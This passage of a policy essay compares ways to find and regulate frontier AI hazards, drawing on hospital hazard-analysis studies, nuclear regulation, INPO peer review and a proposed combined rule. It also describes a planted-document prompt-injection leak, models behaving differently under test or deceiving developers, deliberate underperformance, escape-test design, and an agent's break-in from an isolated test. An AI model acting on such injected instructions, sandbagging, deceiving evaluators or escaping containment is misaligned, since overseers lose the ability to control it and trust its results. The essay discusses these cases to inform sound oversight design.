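- affordances, the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access;
- impact domains, the parts of society or nature that could suffer.

A taxonomy divides these categories into narrower groups and then into individual hazards. These hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add others that suit the system. To find them, assessors imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level while holding the rest constant, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the system succeeding at something dangerous as well as from its mistakes. In more detailed assessments they also examine pairs of aspects, because access to a company's email might be harmless until the model can also deceive people.

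The assessors next trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, a system can add outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document containing a hidden instruction, and the system stores it. Later the system retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, follows the instruction and forwards confidential data to the attacker. Assessors can also work backwards from the leak, which may reveal other ways an attacker could get in.

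Assessors then put the pathway into one of six bands of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood. The most likely band runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the least likely covers chances below 1 in a trillion. To choose a band, assessors can multiply the chances of the steps along the pathway, as reactor analysts do. The broad bands reflect how rough the resulting estimates are.

A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The final report card shows the highest level for each group of aspects, so harmless scenarios can't dilute a serious one. However, twenty moderate scenarios can score the same as one, and readers would see the difference only in the separate tally of scenarios. Adding up the total risk would take further work.

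The method has had little testing. In the 2025 paper, its spreadsheet workbook was an alpha version undergoing "initial user testing". Experts from high-risk industries had reviewed the method and liked how it broke down complex scenarios, but they wanted exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. Wisakanto and colleagues left it to future studies to test how well the method covers hazards and how consistently different people apply it. They acknowledge that its ready-made categories may narrow assessors' thinking and that, like other current methods, it cannot fully deal with unknown unknowns. It is a sensible way to organise a search, but there is no evidence yet that it finds more hazards than a simpler method would.

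### When two teams study the same system

Health care offers more direct evidence about completeness. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studied a London service in which pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. Two teams, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, worked from the same diagram of the service, on the same day and with the same facilitators. One team spent two hours on SWIFT and found 61 risks, while the other spent six hours, including lunch, on a health-care version of FMEA and found 72.

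Fewer than half the risks on each list appeared on the other. Neither list overlapped much with what the service had already learned from incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings. The participants still found the workshops useful, and both teams raised important hazards.

The teams differed in both method and members, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Matching the risks was also difficult. For example, one team recorded a patient not knowing about an invitation as one risk, while the other split it into two. When two researchers first compared the lists separately, their agreement on which risks matched was only moderate, at 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They had to add a category for partial matches and discuss their disagreements.

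Using the same method doesn't seem to make groups find the same risks. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two groups applied failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the same process. The groups mapped the process similarly, but few risks appeared on both lists.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared hazard lists with what went wrong in practice. Two teams from hospitals in the same English trust had used FMEA to study how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The researchers found 22 incidents within the scope of the study in three years of incident reports. Thirteen were of types the teams had listed. The other nine were of types they had not listed, with two involving prescribing the drug by the wrong route and seven involving omitted doses.

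Omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure, and both teams had missed them. Applying the guideword "no" to the step "give the dose" would probably have revealed this hazard within minutes.

The 59 per cent figure isn't a reliable estimate of the share of hazards that FMEA finds, because staff don't report every incident. The reported incidents that matched the teams' lists had also caused little or no harm, so the comparison provides little evidence about rare disasters. But these teams were studying a familiar process that their colleagues carried out every day. A team studying a new general-purpose model has less experience to draw on and will probably miss more.

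### What agreement between teams can't reveal

If two teams each list the hazards they find, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate the total number of hazards. The estimate is the length of one list times the length of the other, divided by the number of hazards on both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. It works for hazards if the teams search independently and every hazard is equally easy to find.

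In the warfarin study, at most 30 of the 61 SWIFT risks could have been on the other list. If exactly 30 were, the estimated total would be 61 × 72 ÷ 30, or about 146. The two lists together would contain 103 different risks, leaving about 43 that neither team found. This estimate could be too high, because the two methods may have led the teams to examine different parts of the service.

The estimate is more likely to be too low when some hazards are much harder to find than others. For example, suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 60 are obvious and 40 are obscure. Each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each obvious hazard, but only a 5 per cent chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team lists 56 hazards, and 49 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of 64, and the combined list has 63, so the teams would think they had missed only one of the 37 hazards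 missing from their lists.

Low overlap is therefore good evidence that each list is incomplete. High overlap is only weak evidence that the combined list is complete, because teams with similar training can overlook the same hazard, as the hospital teams did with omitted doses. Researchers have also begun to use language models in place of experts in hazard analysis, and two teams that ask the same model may agree only because they received the same suggestions.

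Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods with other sources of data. This makes it less likely that every method and source will miss the same hazard, but the teams still can't count the hazards they haven't found.

A different approach is to test whether reviewers can find known gaps. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes planting two or three serious errors in a plausible analysis without telling the decision-maker how many there are. Someone who misses them would probably miss real ones too, but finding them all shows only that a person can spot the kind of error an expert thought to plant.

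The same paper proposes a 90-minute guideword exercise done without automated help, and a test in which an expert reveals unexpected changes to the system and asks how the hazards would shift. The changes include halving the capacity of the human overseers and adding a second copy of the AI system. Having to consider a second copy might well have led a reviewer of one hospital's ordering model to consider 300 copies.

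## Should the list be fixed in advance or left open?

No one can find every hazard, so a regulator has to decide which kind of failure is more tolerable. A developer can comply fully with a closed list and still miss the hazard that causes the next accident. If the law instead imposes an open duty, developers may not know what it requires, and the regulator may struggle to prove that a developer did too little.

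### The case for a fixed list

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a comparison of ways to regulate frontier AI, illustrates the choice with a speed limit. A driver who knows the limit is 70 miles per hour can tell in advance what is legal, and the police can check her speed. If the law only told her to drive "at a reasonable speed", she would have to guess what a court might decide. For AI, a specific rule could require developers to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before release, while a principle could say that frontier systems "should be safe and secure".

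Advance notice lets a developer hire the right experts and build its tests before the model is finished. It also protects the developer from being judged in hindsight. Without it, a prosecutor in the hypothetical hospital accident could say that everyone knows about panic buying, although the developer would have had to pick out that danger from thousands of others beforehand. But a regulator can give useful notice without fixing the list, by telling developers how to search for hazards. The EU's Code of Practice does this, so a developer can at least know whether it has followed the required steps.

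Supporters of fixed lists also want tests that a developer can clearly pass or fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Several of those on domestic safety regulation, including work by Campos, Judge, Manheim and Wasil, call for setting risk categories and acceptable thresholds in advance. Wasil and colleagues would require developers to show that certain risks stay below those thresholds.

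However, a clear test can measure the wrong thing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics because it used a new method of reasoning. Although the threshold was for deciding which models the bill covered, a pass mark for a particular hazard could go out of date in the same way. They add that developers may try to keep their models just below any threshold.

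Equal treatment is another advantage of a fixed list. *From Principles to Rules* warns that broad principles can lead to biased or arbitrary decisions, because they give officials more freedom to treat companies differently. If the law names the hazards, an official can't easily invent a new one for a company that the government dislikes. But the people who write the list can be arbitrary too. The Center for Progressive Reform cites the planner of New Orleans' flood defences, who left some historic hurricanes out of the calculations as outliers, a decision that affected everyone behind the levees.

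Specific rules are usually cheaper to enforce, since an inspector only has to check whether the company followed them. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) argues that leaving companies free to choose how they achieve a required outcome may "lead to catastrophic results". It criticizes the British approach of the time and proposals for an international AI agency on these grounds. This argument supports prescribing methods more than it supports closing the list, because a law could require particular methods of searching for hazards and still leave the list open.

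Companies can also exploit specific rules. *From Principles to Rules* gives the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. An inspector who checked only the test results would have concluded that the cars complied.

The remaining argument is that an open duty never ends. Ball, a former White House adviser, writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026) that frontier AI's risks are too broad for a single licensing body to handle. He also worries that the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on such a body. He would begin with transparency about the most serious categories, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and long-range autonomous systems, and have private organisations check companies' claims.

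Developers who fear endless additions to the list need a good procedure for removing entries more than they need a closed list. Even a short list can grow without limit if nobody can remove anything from it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a federal regulator set standards that never fall below a level already set. This would stop companies from lobbying to weaken the standards, but it could also make it harder to drop a requirement that turned out to be useless. The NRC dropped some of the requirements it had added after Three Mile Island for that reason.

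### The case for an open duty

Coglianese and Crum (2025) make the fullest argument for an open duty in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They write that a guardrail works because engineers know where the road goes, but regulators don't know where AI is going. They therefore want regulators to make companies keep AI on a "leash", a flexible system with people continuously in charge.

Management-based regulation makes each company responsible for finding the hazards of its own systems. The company must write a plan for identifying and monitoring those risks, carry out protective procedures and record the changes it makes. Regulators or outside auditors can then inspect the plan and check whether the company followed it.

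Coglianese and Crum argue that fixed rules suit AI badly because it has so many uses and changes so quickly. For example, a regulator might forbid developers from using race as a variable, but the model could still discriminate by using postal codes, which often correlate with race. A company with a duty to look for discrimination would have to check for this even after removing race as a variable.

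The variety of AI's hazards is also a problem for the company searching for them. Coglianese and Crum mention a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of over 1,000 AI risks, far more than anyone could study closely for each model. To decide when regulation is justified, they suggest first asking, "What's the worst that can happen because of the AI?" This works well for a program that recommends films, because the worst outcome may be that customers cancel their subscriptions. It is less helpful for a general-purpose model, because people can imagine many ways it could cause mass deaths and have little basis for deciding which to investigate.

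Some evidence from other industries suggests that management-based regulation works. Coglianese and Crum cite research finding that toxic air pollution fell in American states that required companies to plan how to prevent it. Foodborne illness also fell after regulators required food producers to plan for hazards. But these companies already knew which harms they had to prevent and were looking for causes within their own factories. The results are therefore better evidence that companies can find new causes of a familiar harm than that they can find a harm nobody has considered.

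Supporters of an open duty also point out that developers usually learn about hazards before regulators do, because they run the first tests, see how models behave during training and can study how customers use them. *From Principles to Rules* puts the burden of working out what is safe on the companies, which are more likely to have the expertise.

But a company may not report a danger it finds. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, but reported this to the Japanese regulator only four days before the 2011 tsunami. *From Principles to Rules* acknowledges that market pressure will probably lead developers to spend too little on safety, because other people bear some of the cost of an accident. It therefore recommends requirements to share information, powers to investigate, and possibly regulators who work permanently in developers' offices.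 The regulator also needs enough expertise to recognise a poor search. Otherwise, an open duty mostly leaves each company to decide whether it has looked hard enough.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the duty to large developers rather than to particular models. For example, a law might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. They argue that dangerous properties are still too "murky and contested" to trigger legal duties, and that the main task for now is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Their approach would also cover hazards that no test of a finished model can reveal, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. Ball's later proposal for transparency about a few serious categories of hazard is compatible with this approach, because a law can require companies to report on named hazards without using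 those hazards to decide which companies it covers.

Another argument against a fixed list is that people stop looking for hazards that aren't on it. In 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that companies and regulators in the American nuclear industry put so much work into complying with complex rules that they "equated" compliance with safety.

Even a hazard the NRC had recognised could go unresolved indefinitely. According to the President's Commission, the NRC labelled some problems "generic", and a company applying for a licence did not have to solve a generic problem first. The agency had no strict procedure for making sure somebody else solved it in time, so the label could become a convenient way to put off a difficult decision.

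This is good evidence against relying on a list alone, but it doesn't show that an open duty would have worked better. Since 1971, the General Design Criteria had made applicants responsible for safety matters the criteria omitted, and the industry still neglected small leaks. AI companies have also been free to look beyond any list when writing their own frameworks, yet most of the twelve that SaferAI assessed scored close to zero on searching for unknown risks. In its *Commission Recommendations*, the President's Commission went beyond open wording by asking the regulator itself to consider the full range of safety matters, including those outside the official "safety-related" category, and to pay more attention to multiple failures.

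An open duty is still the better starting point for frontier AI, provided that a capable regulator checks companies' searches for hazards. The gaps in a closed list will grow as models change, whereas a regulator can make an open duty less vague by publishing guidance and examining how companies comply. *From Principles to Rules* similarly recommends broad principles with close oversight at first, then more specific rules as good practices emerge. Some requirements can be specific from the start, such as the kinds of information that developers must report. Coglianese and Crum also accept targeted rules, and suggest that a regulator could require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when someone asks how to harm themselves.

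### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Critics of comparing AI with nuclear technology point out that AI is software, has many purposes and develops unusually fast. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, because it can warn policymakers about approaches that are likely to fail. But the differences matter for anyone who wants to copy the nuclear method of choosing events.

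A reactor's design changes slowly, so a list of its possible accidents can remain relevant for decades, but an AI model's abilities can change without further training. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that some models perform much better when they have more time to reason, and that developers combine models with other software. A regulator that tests a model in January may therefore learn little about what customers can do with it in June.

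Physical limits also help nuclear engineers define the worst case. For example, the amount of metal around the fuel limits how much hydrogen can form when that metal reacts with steam. Engineers can calculate that limit without seeing a core melt. Computing power limits how many copies of an AI model can run at once, but nobody has a similar calculation for the ways people might misuse them.

Reactor analysts can also count how often pumps and valves fail, and use the results to estimate how often accidents will happen. AI developers have no such record for catastrophic events. Counting past attacks would be of limited help anyway, because attackers change their methods when they discover a weakness or meet a better defence. For misuse, nuclear security may be a better model than reactor safety. The NRC chooses the attackers that a plant must resist by studying intelligence and using judgment,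 rather than calculating how often each attack will occur.

Testing is also less reliable for AI than for equipment such as pumps, because a model may behave differently if it can recognise a test. *From Principles to Rules* warns that models able to deceive people would be extremely hard to evaluate. In some experiments, models have seemed to deceive their developers. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan described this evidence as preliminary and said people disagreed about whether it predicted behaviour in ordinary use. The problem affects both approaches, because a model could hide a capability that is on a fixed list or give its developer no reason to suspect a hazard that isn't listed.

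Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reply that reactor regulators also began with little operating experience. They started prescribing the accidents that reactors must be designed to withstand in the 1960s, before the first probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants appeared in 1975, so the original list depended largely on engineering judgment. This is a good answer to the objection that regulators can't list AI hazards until they know how often accidents happen.

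A record without accidents is a poor reason to trust the first list of hazards. In nuclear power, the early emphasis on large pipe breaks left operators unprepared for the small leak at Three Mile Island, and more experience did not correct the mistake by itself. The President's Commission found that after years of operation without evidence of harm to the public, the belief that nuclear power was safe had grown into a conviction. Regulators could easily become overconfident about AI in the same way if several years pass without a catastrophe.

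Early reactor regulators also had more time to learn. Each plant took years to build, and operators could apply lessons from one plant to similar ones for decades. AI developers often release a new model within months of the last, so regulators may still be studying one generation when the next arrives. Nuclear history supports writing an early list by judgment, but an AI regulator should revise its list faster than the NRC did.

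### How long hazards stay off the list

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the speed of revision matters. Suppose *r* relevant hazards appear each year, a regulator reviews the list every *T* years, and each addition takes another *d* years to come into force.

A hazard that appears just after a review has to wait almost *T* years for the next one, while a hazard that appears just before a review hardly waits at all. If hazards appear evenly over time, the average wait is *T*/2. Adding the time needed to change the rules gives *T*/2 + *d* years without coverage. Multiplying this by the number of new hazards each year gives the average number uncovered at any moment:

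*r*(*T*/2 + *d*)

With two new hazards a year, the results are:

| Time between reviews | Time to make an addition | Average number of uncovered hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 5 |
| 3 years | 3 months | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 1 year | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1 |

More frequent reviews help more than faster additions in this example, but only because additions take a year at most. For each of the five events described earlier, the NRC took at least six years to regulate it after an official document had discussed it. If every addition took six years, an average of 12 hazards would be missing from the list even with daily reviews.

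The formula assumes that reviewers notice every hazard at the first opportunity. If they have only a 50 per cent chance of noticing a hazard at each review, the average wait increases by one full review period. The slowest arrangement in the table then leaves 11 hazards uncovered, and the fastest leaves 2. If reviewers never notice one in ten hazards, the missed hazards accumulate at one every five years, however quickly the regulator adds to the list.

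An open duty can shorten the delay because a developer that notices an unlisted hazard must act without waiting for the next review. It does not help with hazards that the developer also misses. The model also treats every hazard as equally serious, although leaving one route to a pandemic off the list could matter more than ten minor omissions.

Adding hazards quickly also leaves less time to test for each one, because developers' testing time is limited. Suppose a developer has 1,000 days of expert testing a year, divided equally among the hazards on the list. With five hazards, each gets 200 days. If the regulator adds two hazards a year and removes none, the list has 25 hazards after ten years, and each gets 40 days.

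Suppose a regime divides 1,000 days of testing equally among the hazards on its list. Suppose also that the safeguards against each hazard have one serious flaw, and that each day of testing has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If the list has five hazards, each gets 200 days, and the chance of finding its flaw is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87 per cent. If the list grows to 25 hazards, each gets 40 days, and the chance falls to about 33 per cent. The testers then find about eight flaws on average instead of four, but fewer than two of them are in the safeguards for the original five hazards. If those five are by far the most dangerous, the longer list makes the public less safe.

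The developer could avoid this by increasing its budget or spending more time on the worst hazards. The regulator could also set a minimum amount of testing for those hazards and remove entries that no longer matter. An open duty has the same problem, because searching for new hazards also takes time, and each one found adds to the testing.

### Learning through peer review

Companies can learn about some hazards without any change to the rules. David Victor, a professor of public policy, argued in the L.A. Times in September 2026 that regulation has two jobs that people should keep separate. One is to learn about new risks and help companies avoid them, and the other is to impose binding rules and punish companies that break them. He recommends that AI companies copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which does the first job for American nuclear plants. Victor serves on INPO's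 advisory board, so he isn't a neutral judge of its success.

After Three Mile Island, the President's Commission concluded that meeting government requirements did not guarantee safety, and told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The industry then created INPO, which organises experts from different companies to inspect each other's plants. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO also monitors operating data continuously, collects lessons from plants around the world and shares the best practices it finds.

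Membership in INPO is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO can also advise its members about a new hazard without first meeting the cost test in the NRC's backfit rule. In the model above, a warning from INPO could greatly reduce the time between noticing a hazard and acting on it.

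MIT research in 1998 modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That suggests the plants were better run, but it is only indirect evidence that INPO prevents disasters. Severe reactor accidents are rare in any case, and the NRC strengthened its own rules during the same period.

Nuclear operators also have unusually strong reasons to help each other. An accident at one plant can damage public confidence in all of them. The blogger aashishreddy explains that under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, every operator may have to pay an extra insurance premium after a major accident at another company's plant. According to Camacho, insurers also refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

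AI companies may be less willing to cooperate. Victor expects few of them to lend key employees to a review body or risk exposing their intellectual property. He thinks the body could instead hire engineers who are worried about AI safety. He also thinks it could begin with a few large American companies, because they control most of the frontier market. He notes that industries often regulate themselves because they fear stricter government rules, but he doubts that the American government can still make that threat credible.

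Companies with unfamiliar technology may be the least likely to join a review body. In April 2026, nine companies were taking part in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, but only one of them belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, for example, said it was too early to commit fully because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. INPO acknowledges that it developed its methods around large conventional plants. An AI review body could likewise have good information about established developers and very little about a newcomer using a different method.

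AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their work more closely. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed "embedded evaluators" inside companies, and in November OpenAI announced an arrangement with four outside organisations. Victor thinks Amodei's proposal has a similar purpose to INPO but lacks the independence it needs. At INPO, experts from rival companies join the reviews, and the lessons go to the whole industry. An evaluator inside one AI company could find a new hazard without other developers hearing about it.

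Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) also think AI can benefit from the experience of voluntary safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power. Their paper, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, makes recommendations for national regulators and for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. In 2010, the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered an equivalent of INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

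Substituting peer review for government regulation would be risky even if INPO's reviews are excellent, because companies can leave INPO but can't opt out of the NRC's rules. Governments may still be tempted to do it. Camacho reports that Nieh has defended plans to reduce NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.

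## What would a rule that combines both contain?

A combined rule would fix some requirements in advance and oblige developers to look for unlisted hazards. In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, proposed something close to this. Developers would have to guarantee that certain unacceptable events cannot happen, and would estimate the likelihood and severity of everything else.

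### Guarantees and estimates

A pass-or-fail test covers only the accidents someone chose to include, while a probabilistic assessment covers many more but depends on uncertain estimates. Touzet and colleagues want both, because they think the probability of some extreme harms "must be zero", which an estimate can't establish.

They also appeal to precedent. They reviewed five industries and report that all of them mix the two methods:

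| Industry | Pass-or-fail element | Probabilistic element |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must survive preset accidents | Analysts estimate how often the core would be damaged and what would follow |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Companies rate hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score known software flaws by severity, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Insurers and companies simulate expected losses |
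| Finance | Banks must withstand a fixed, severe recession or market fall | Banks model, for example, the daily loss they should exceed only 5 per cent of the time |
| US Navy submarines | Engineers need verifiable evidence that the hull will stay watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Engineers estimate probabilities only for some new technologies, such as lithium-ion batteries |

The review shows that mixing the methods is normal, but it gives weaker support for demanding zero probability. A severity score for a software flaw does not guarantee safety. A reactor can pass the pipe-break test and still melt down in a different accident. Even the Navy's programme aims only for "maximum reasonable assurance". These industries support a more modest claim, that a system can withstand a particular event under stated assumptions.

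Touzet and colleagues accept that developers can't yet give firm guarantees about AI models. General-purpose models can do so many things that nobody can write a complete and stable list of accidents. Models sometimes find ways around the rules meant to constrain them. Developers also can't directly test a catastrophe such as losing control of a model, and they can't examine its parts separately as engineers do with a reactor. The paper therefore calls for urgent research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

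Until that research succeeds, a regulator can apply pass-or-fail tests to a model's surroundings. For example, an inspector can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, even though nobody can prove that the agent inside will never try to leave.

### A limit on harm

A developer needs to know how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

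A limit also has to specify whether it applies to each model or to the whole industry. Suppose each model is allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe. With 40 models in use, the combined chance is about 1 in 2,500 a year, so a regulator who cares about the public's total risk needs a limit for the whole industry. A trick that defeats one developer's safeguards may also work on similar systems elsewhere, which Mehta (2026) gives in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* as another reason to look across companies.

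The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would have outside assessors judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with no fixed limit of this kind. This is more flexible, but a developer could use very optimistic forecasts to justify a very large risk.

Nobody can reliably measure a 1 in 100,000 risk from AI, which is an obvious objection to a numerical limit. Koessler and colleagues add that companies would have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They still recommend setting limits, but mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. Developers would then test for those capabilities, which is easier than predicting deaths. Companies would also gain less from a low estimate if permission to release a model didn't depend on it.

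### Scenarios with a prescribed test

The first tier of a combined rule would contain a few named scenarios, each with a test that the regulator prescribes. The regulator could instead name only the hazard and let each developer write the scenario, as the EU's Code of Practice does for its four specified risks. That suits unusual models better, but it makes companies' results hard to compare.

The regulator might specify that an agent under test has every tool customers will get, that it is trying to escape, and that one safeguard has already failed. Decoy computers would stand in for the internet, so an escape would hurt nobody. The developer would pass if the agent reached none of the decoys in 300 runs.

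If the agent escaped in 1 of 100 runs on average, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. Seeing 300 clean runs is therefore fairly good evidence that the escape rate is below 1 in 100. Equally good evidence for a rate below 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 clean runs. Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does outside them.

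The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that proposed requirements for severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that don't exist yet, including ways to measure loss of control. This is a good reason to start with scenarios that people already know how to test. For example, network logs can show whether an agent reached another computer, even if nobody can measure loss of control in general.

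### Hazards that need a safety case

Other serious hazards could go in a second tier, where the developer must make a convincing argument instead of passing a prescribed test. Reactor regulation has a similar second tier, called design extension conditions. The regulator might accept a short risk assessment for a hazard it knows little about, or require a full safety case.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case that a model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance a year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer has to state the conditions under which the argument holds. The sketch also allows for some improvement after release, such as a year's expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

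Safety cases can give false confidence because they are hard to write well and their flaws can be hard to spot. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They want developers to build the safety argument throughout a system's life, starting before training, rather than test the finished model and report that they found nothing wrong. A regulator could enforce this by asking for a first draft before training begins and paying an independent team to look for flaws in it.

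Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety-case arguments into rigid standards. Separate tiers help avoid this, because the regulator can fix the tests for a few scenarios and let developers make their own arguments about the rest.

### What could replace accident frequency?

Since AI regulators can't yet calculate accident frequencies, they need another entry test. Each of the main alternatives can be gamed:

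| Evidence for adding a hazard | How someone could game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A model demonstrates the dangerous capability | The developer tests half-heartedly, or the model underperforms on purpose | Give outside testers full access |
| The harm would be severe | A company counts one large harm as many small incidents, or a critic describes an implausible disaster | Publish every step from hazard to harm and invite challenges |
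| A near miss occurs | The company doesn't look for near misses, or dismisses them as part of a test | Inspect logs at random and punish concealment |
| Experts consider the harm likely enough | Whoever chooses the experts influences the answer | Draw them by lot from a large pool and publish each estimate |

The best combination is probably severity plus any one of the other three. OpenAI tracks a hazard in its Preparedness Framework only if it passes all five of the company's tests, so a severe hazard that nobody can measure stays off the list. Under the combined rule, a near miss could be enough to add it. The list would be longer, but most new entries could start in the safety-case tier, where they would take up less of the time available for prescribed tests.

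Regulators should also be wary when a company claims its testers found nothing. Mehta suggests weighting testers' hours by their access to the model. With the paper's placeholder weights, 1,000 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 1,000, while 1,000 hours through the public interface count as 200. Hours by less independent testers are discounted further.

Mehta also proposes an overall score that multiplies the computing power used to train a model by its autonomy and its reach into other systems. A powerful model in a sealed environment would score almost zero because its reach is almost zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value for reach, so that a capable model never counts as harmless just because it is isolated. The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the need for this minimum, because the agent was supposed to be isolated.

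Any sharp threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. Mehta would tighten ordinary safeguards gradually as measurements change, but impose stricter ones immediately if a model crossed a danger threshold announced in advance.

### Searches, reports and reviews

A combined rule would require each developer to search for unlisted hazards at set times and report what it finds. The developer could do this alone, or the regulator could require a second team to search separately. A second team would cost more, but when two teams studied the same warfarin service, each missed many risks that the other found.

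The duty to report also has to begin before anyone is hurt. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model but never see the damage that follows elsewhere. The paper would justify acting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the eventual damage. The FRONTIER Act is broader in this respect, because it would treat a theft of model parameters or a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

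Developers can reasonably object that they provoke bad behaviour in tests all the time and shouldn't have to report each instance, but a broad exemption for testing can leave out the most useful warnings. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that covers only incidents outside "structured testing" and only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of an unreleased model, so either limit might exclude it. A better exemption would apply only if all the effects stayed inside the test environment. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI to the FRONTIER Act because of the break-in.

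The regulator should review the list ahead of schedule after certain events, such as an agent affecting an outside system, two companies reporting the same unlisted hazard, or a required safeguard failing. If this led to too many reviews, each could begin with a one-week check to decide whether a longer review was worthwhile. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors of the largest developers would have seven days to report that new information had invalidated an earlier finding of adequate safety.

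### A decision-maker with a deadline

A legislature can approve every addition itself or delegate the choice to an agency. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that passing legislation is generally harder and takes more resources than making an agency rule. But American agencies can be slow too. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), public comment on complex rules may take 180 days, and White House review of a significant final rule can take another 90. Those two steps can add up to about nine months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments.

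An agency can skip advance notice if it has "good cause", such as an emergency. Courts have sometimes upheld this exception years after the emergency that prompted it, so an interim rule needs an expiry date. The agency also needs a deadline for its permanent decision, and a consequence for missing it. For example, the hazard could enter the safety-case tier automatically for a year unless the agency published its reasons for refusing. This would admit some weak candidates, but only temporarily. The NRC had no such deadline for the five nuclear events described earlier.

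Several published proposals would let officials act quickly, but they differ in what officials could do:

| Proposal | Main power | Time limits and conditions | Weakness for unlisted hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model | Provisional orders expire after 45 days and final ones after 90 | Officials can't add to the routes to catastrophe in the statute |
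| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | Companies report incidents within 15 days | It excludes incidents during structured testing |
| Mehta's early-warning system | A coordinator sends reports to expert groups with prepared responses | The coordinator reviews the reporting categories at least yearly, and sooner in an emergency | Companies would take part voluntarily at first |
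| ROOT CAUSE Act | A board investigates major cyber incidents, including AI-linked attacks | A majority of the board must approve each investigation | The board can't make or enforce rules |

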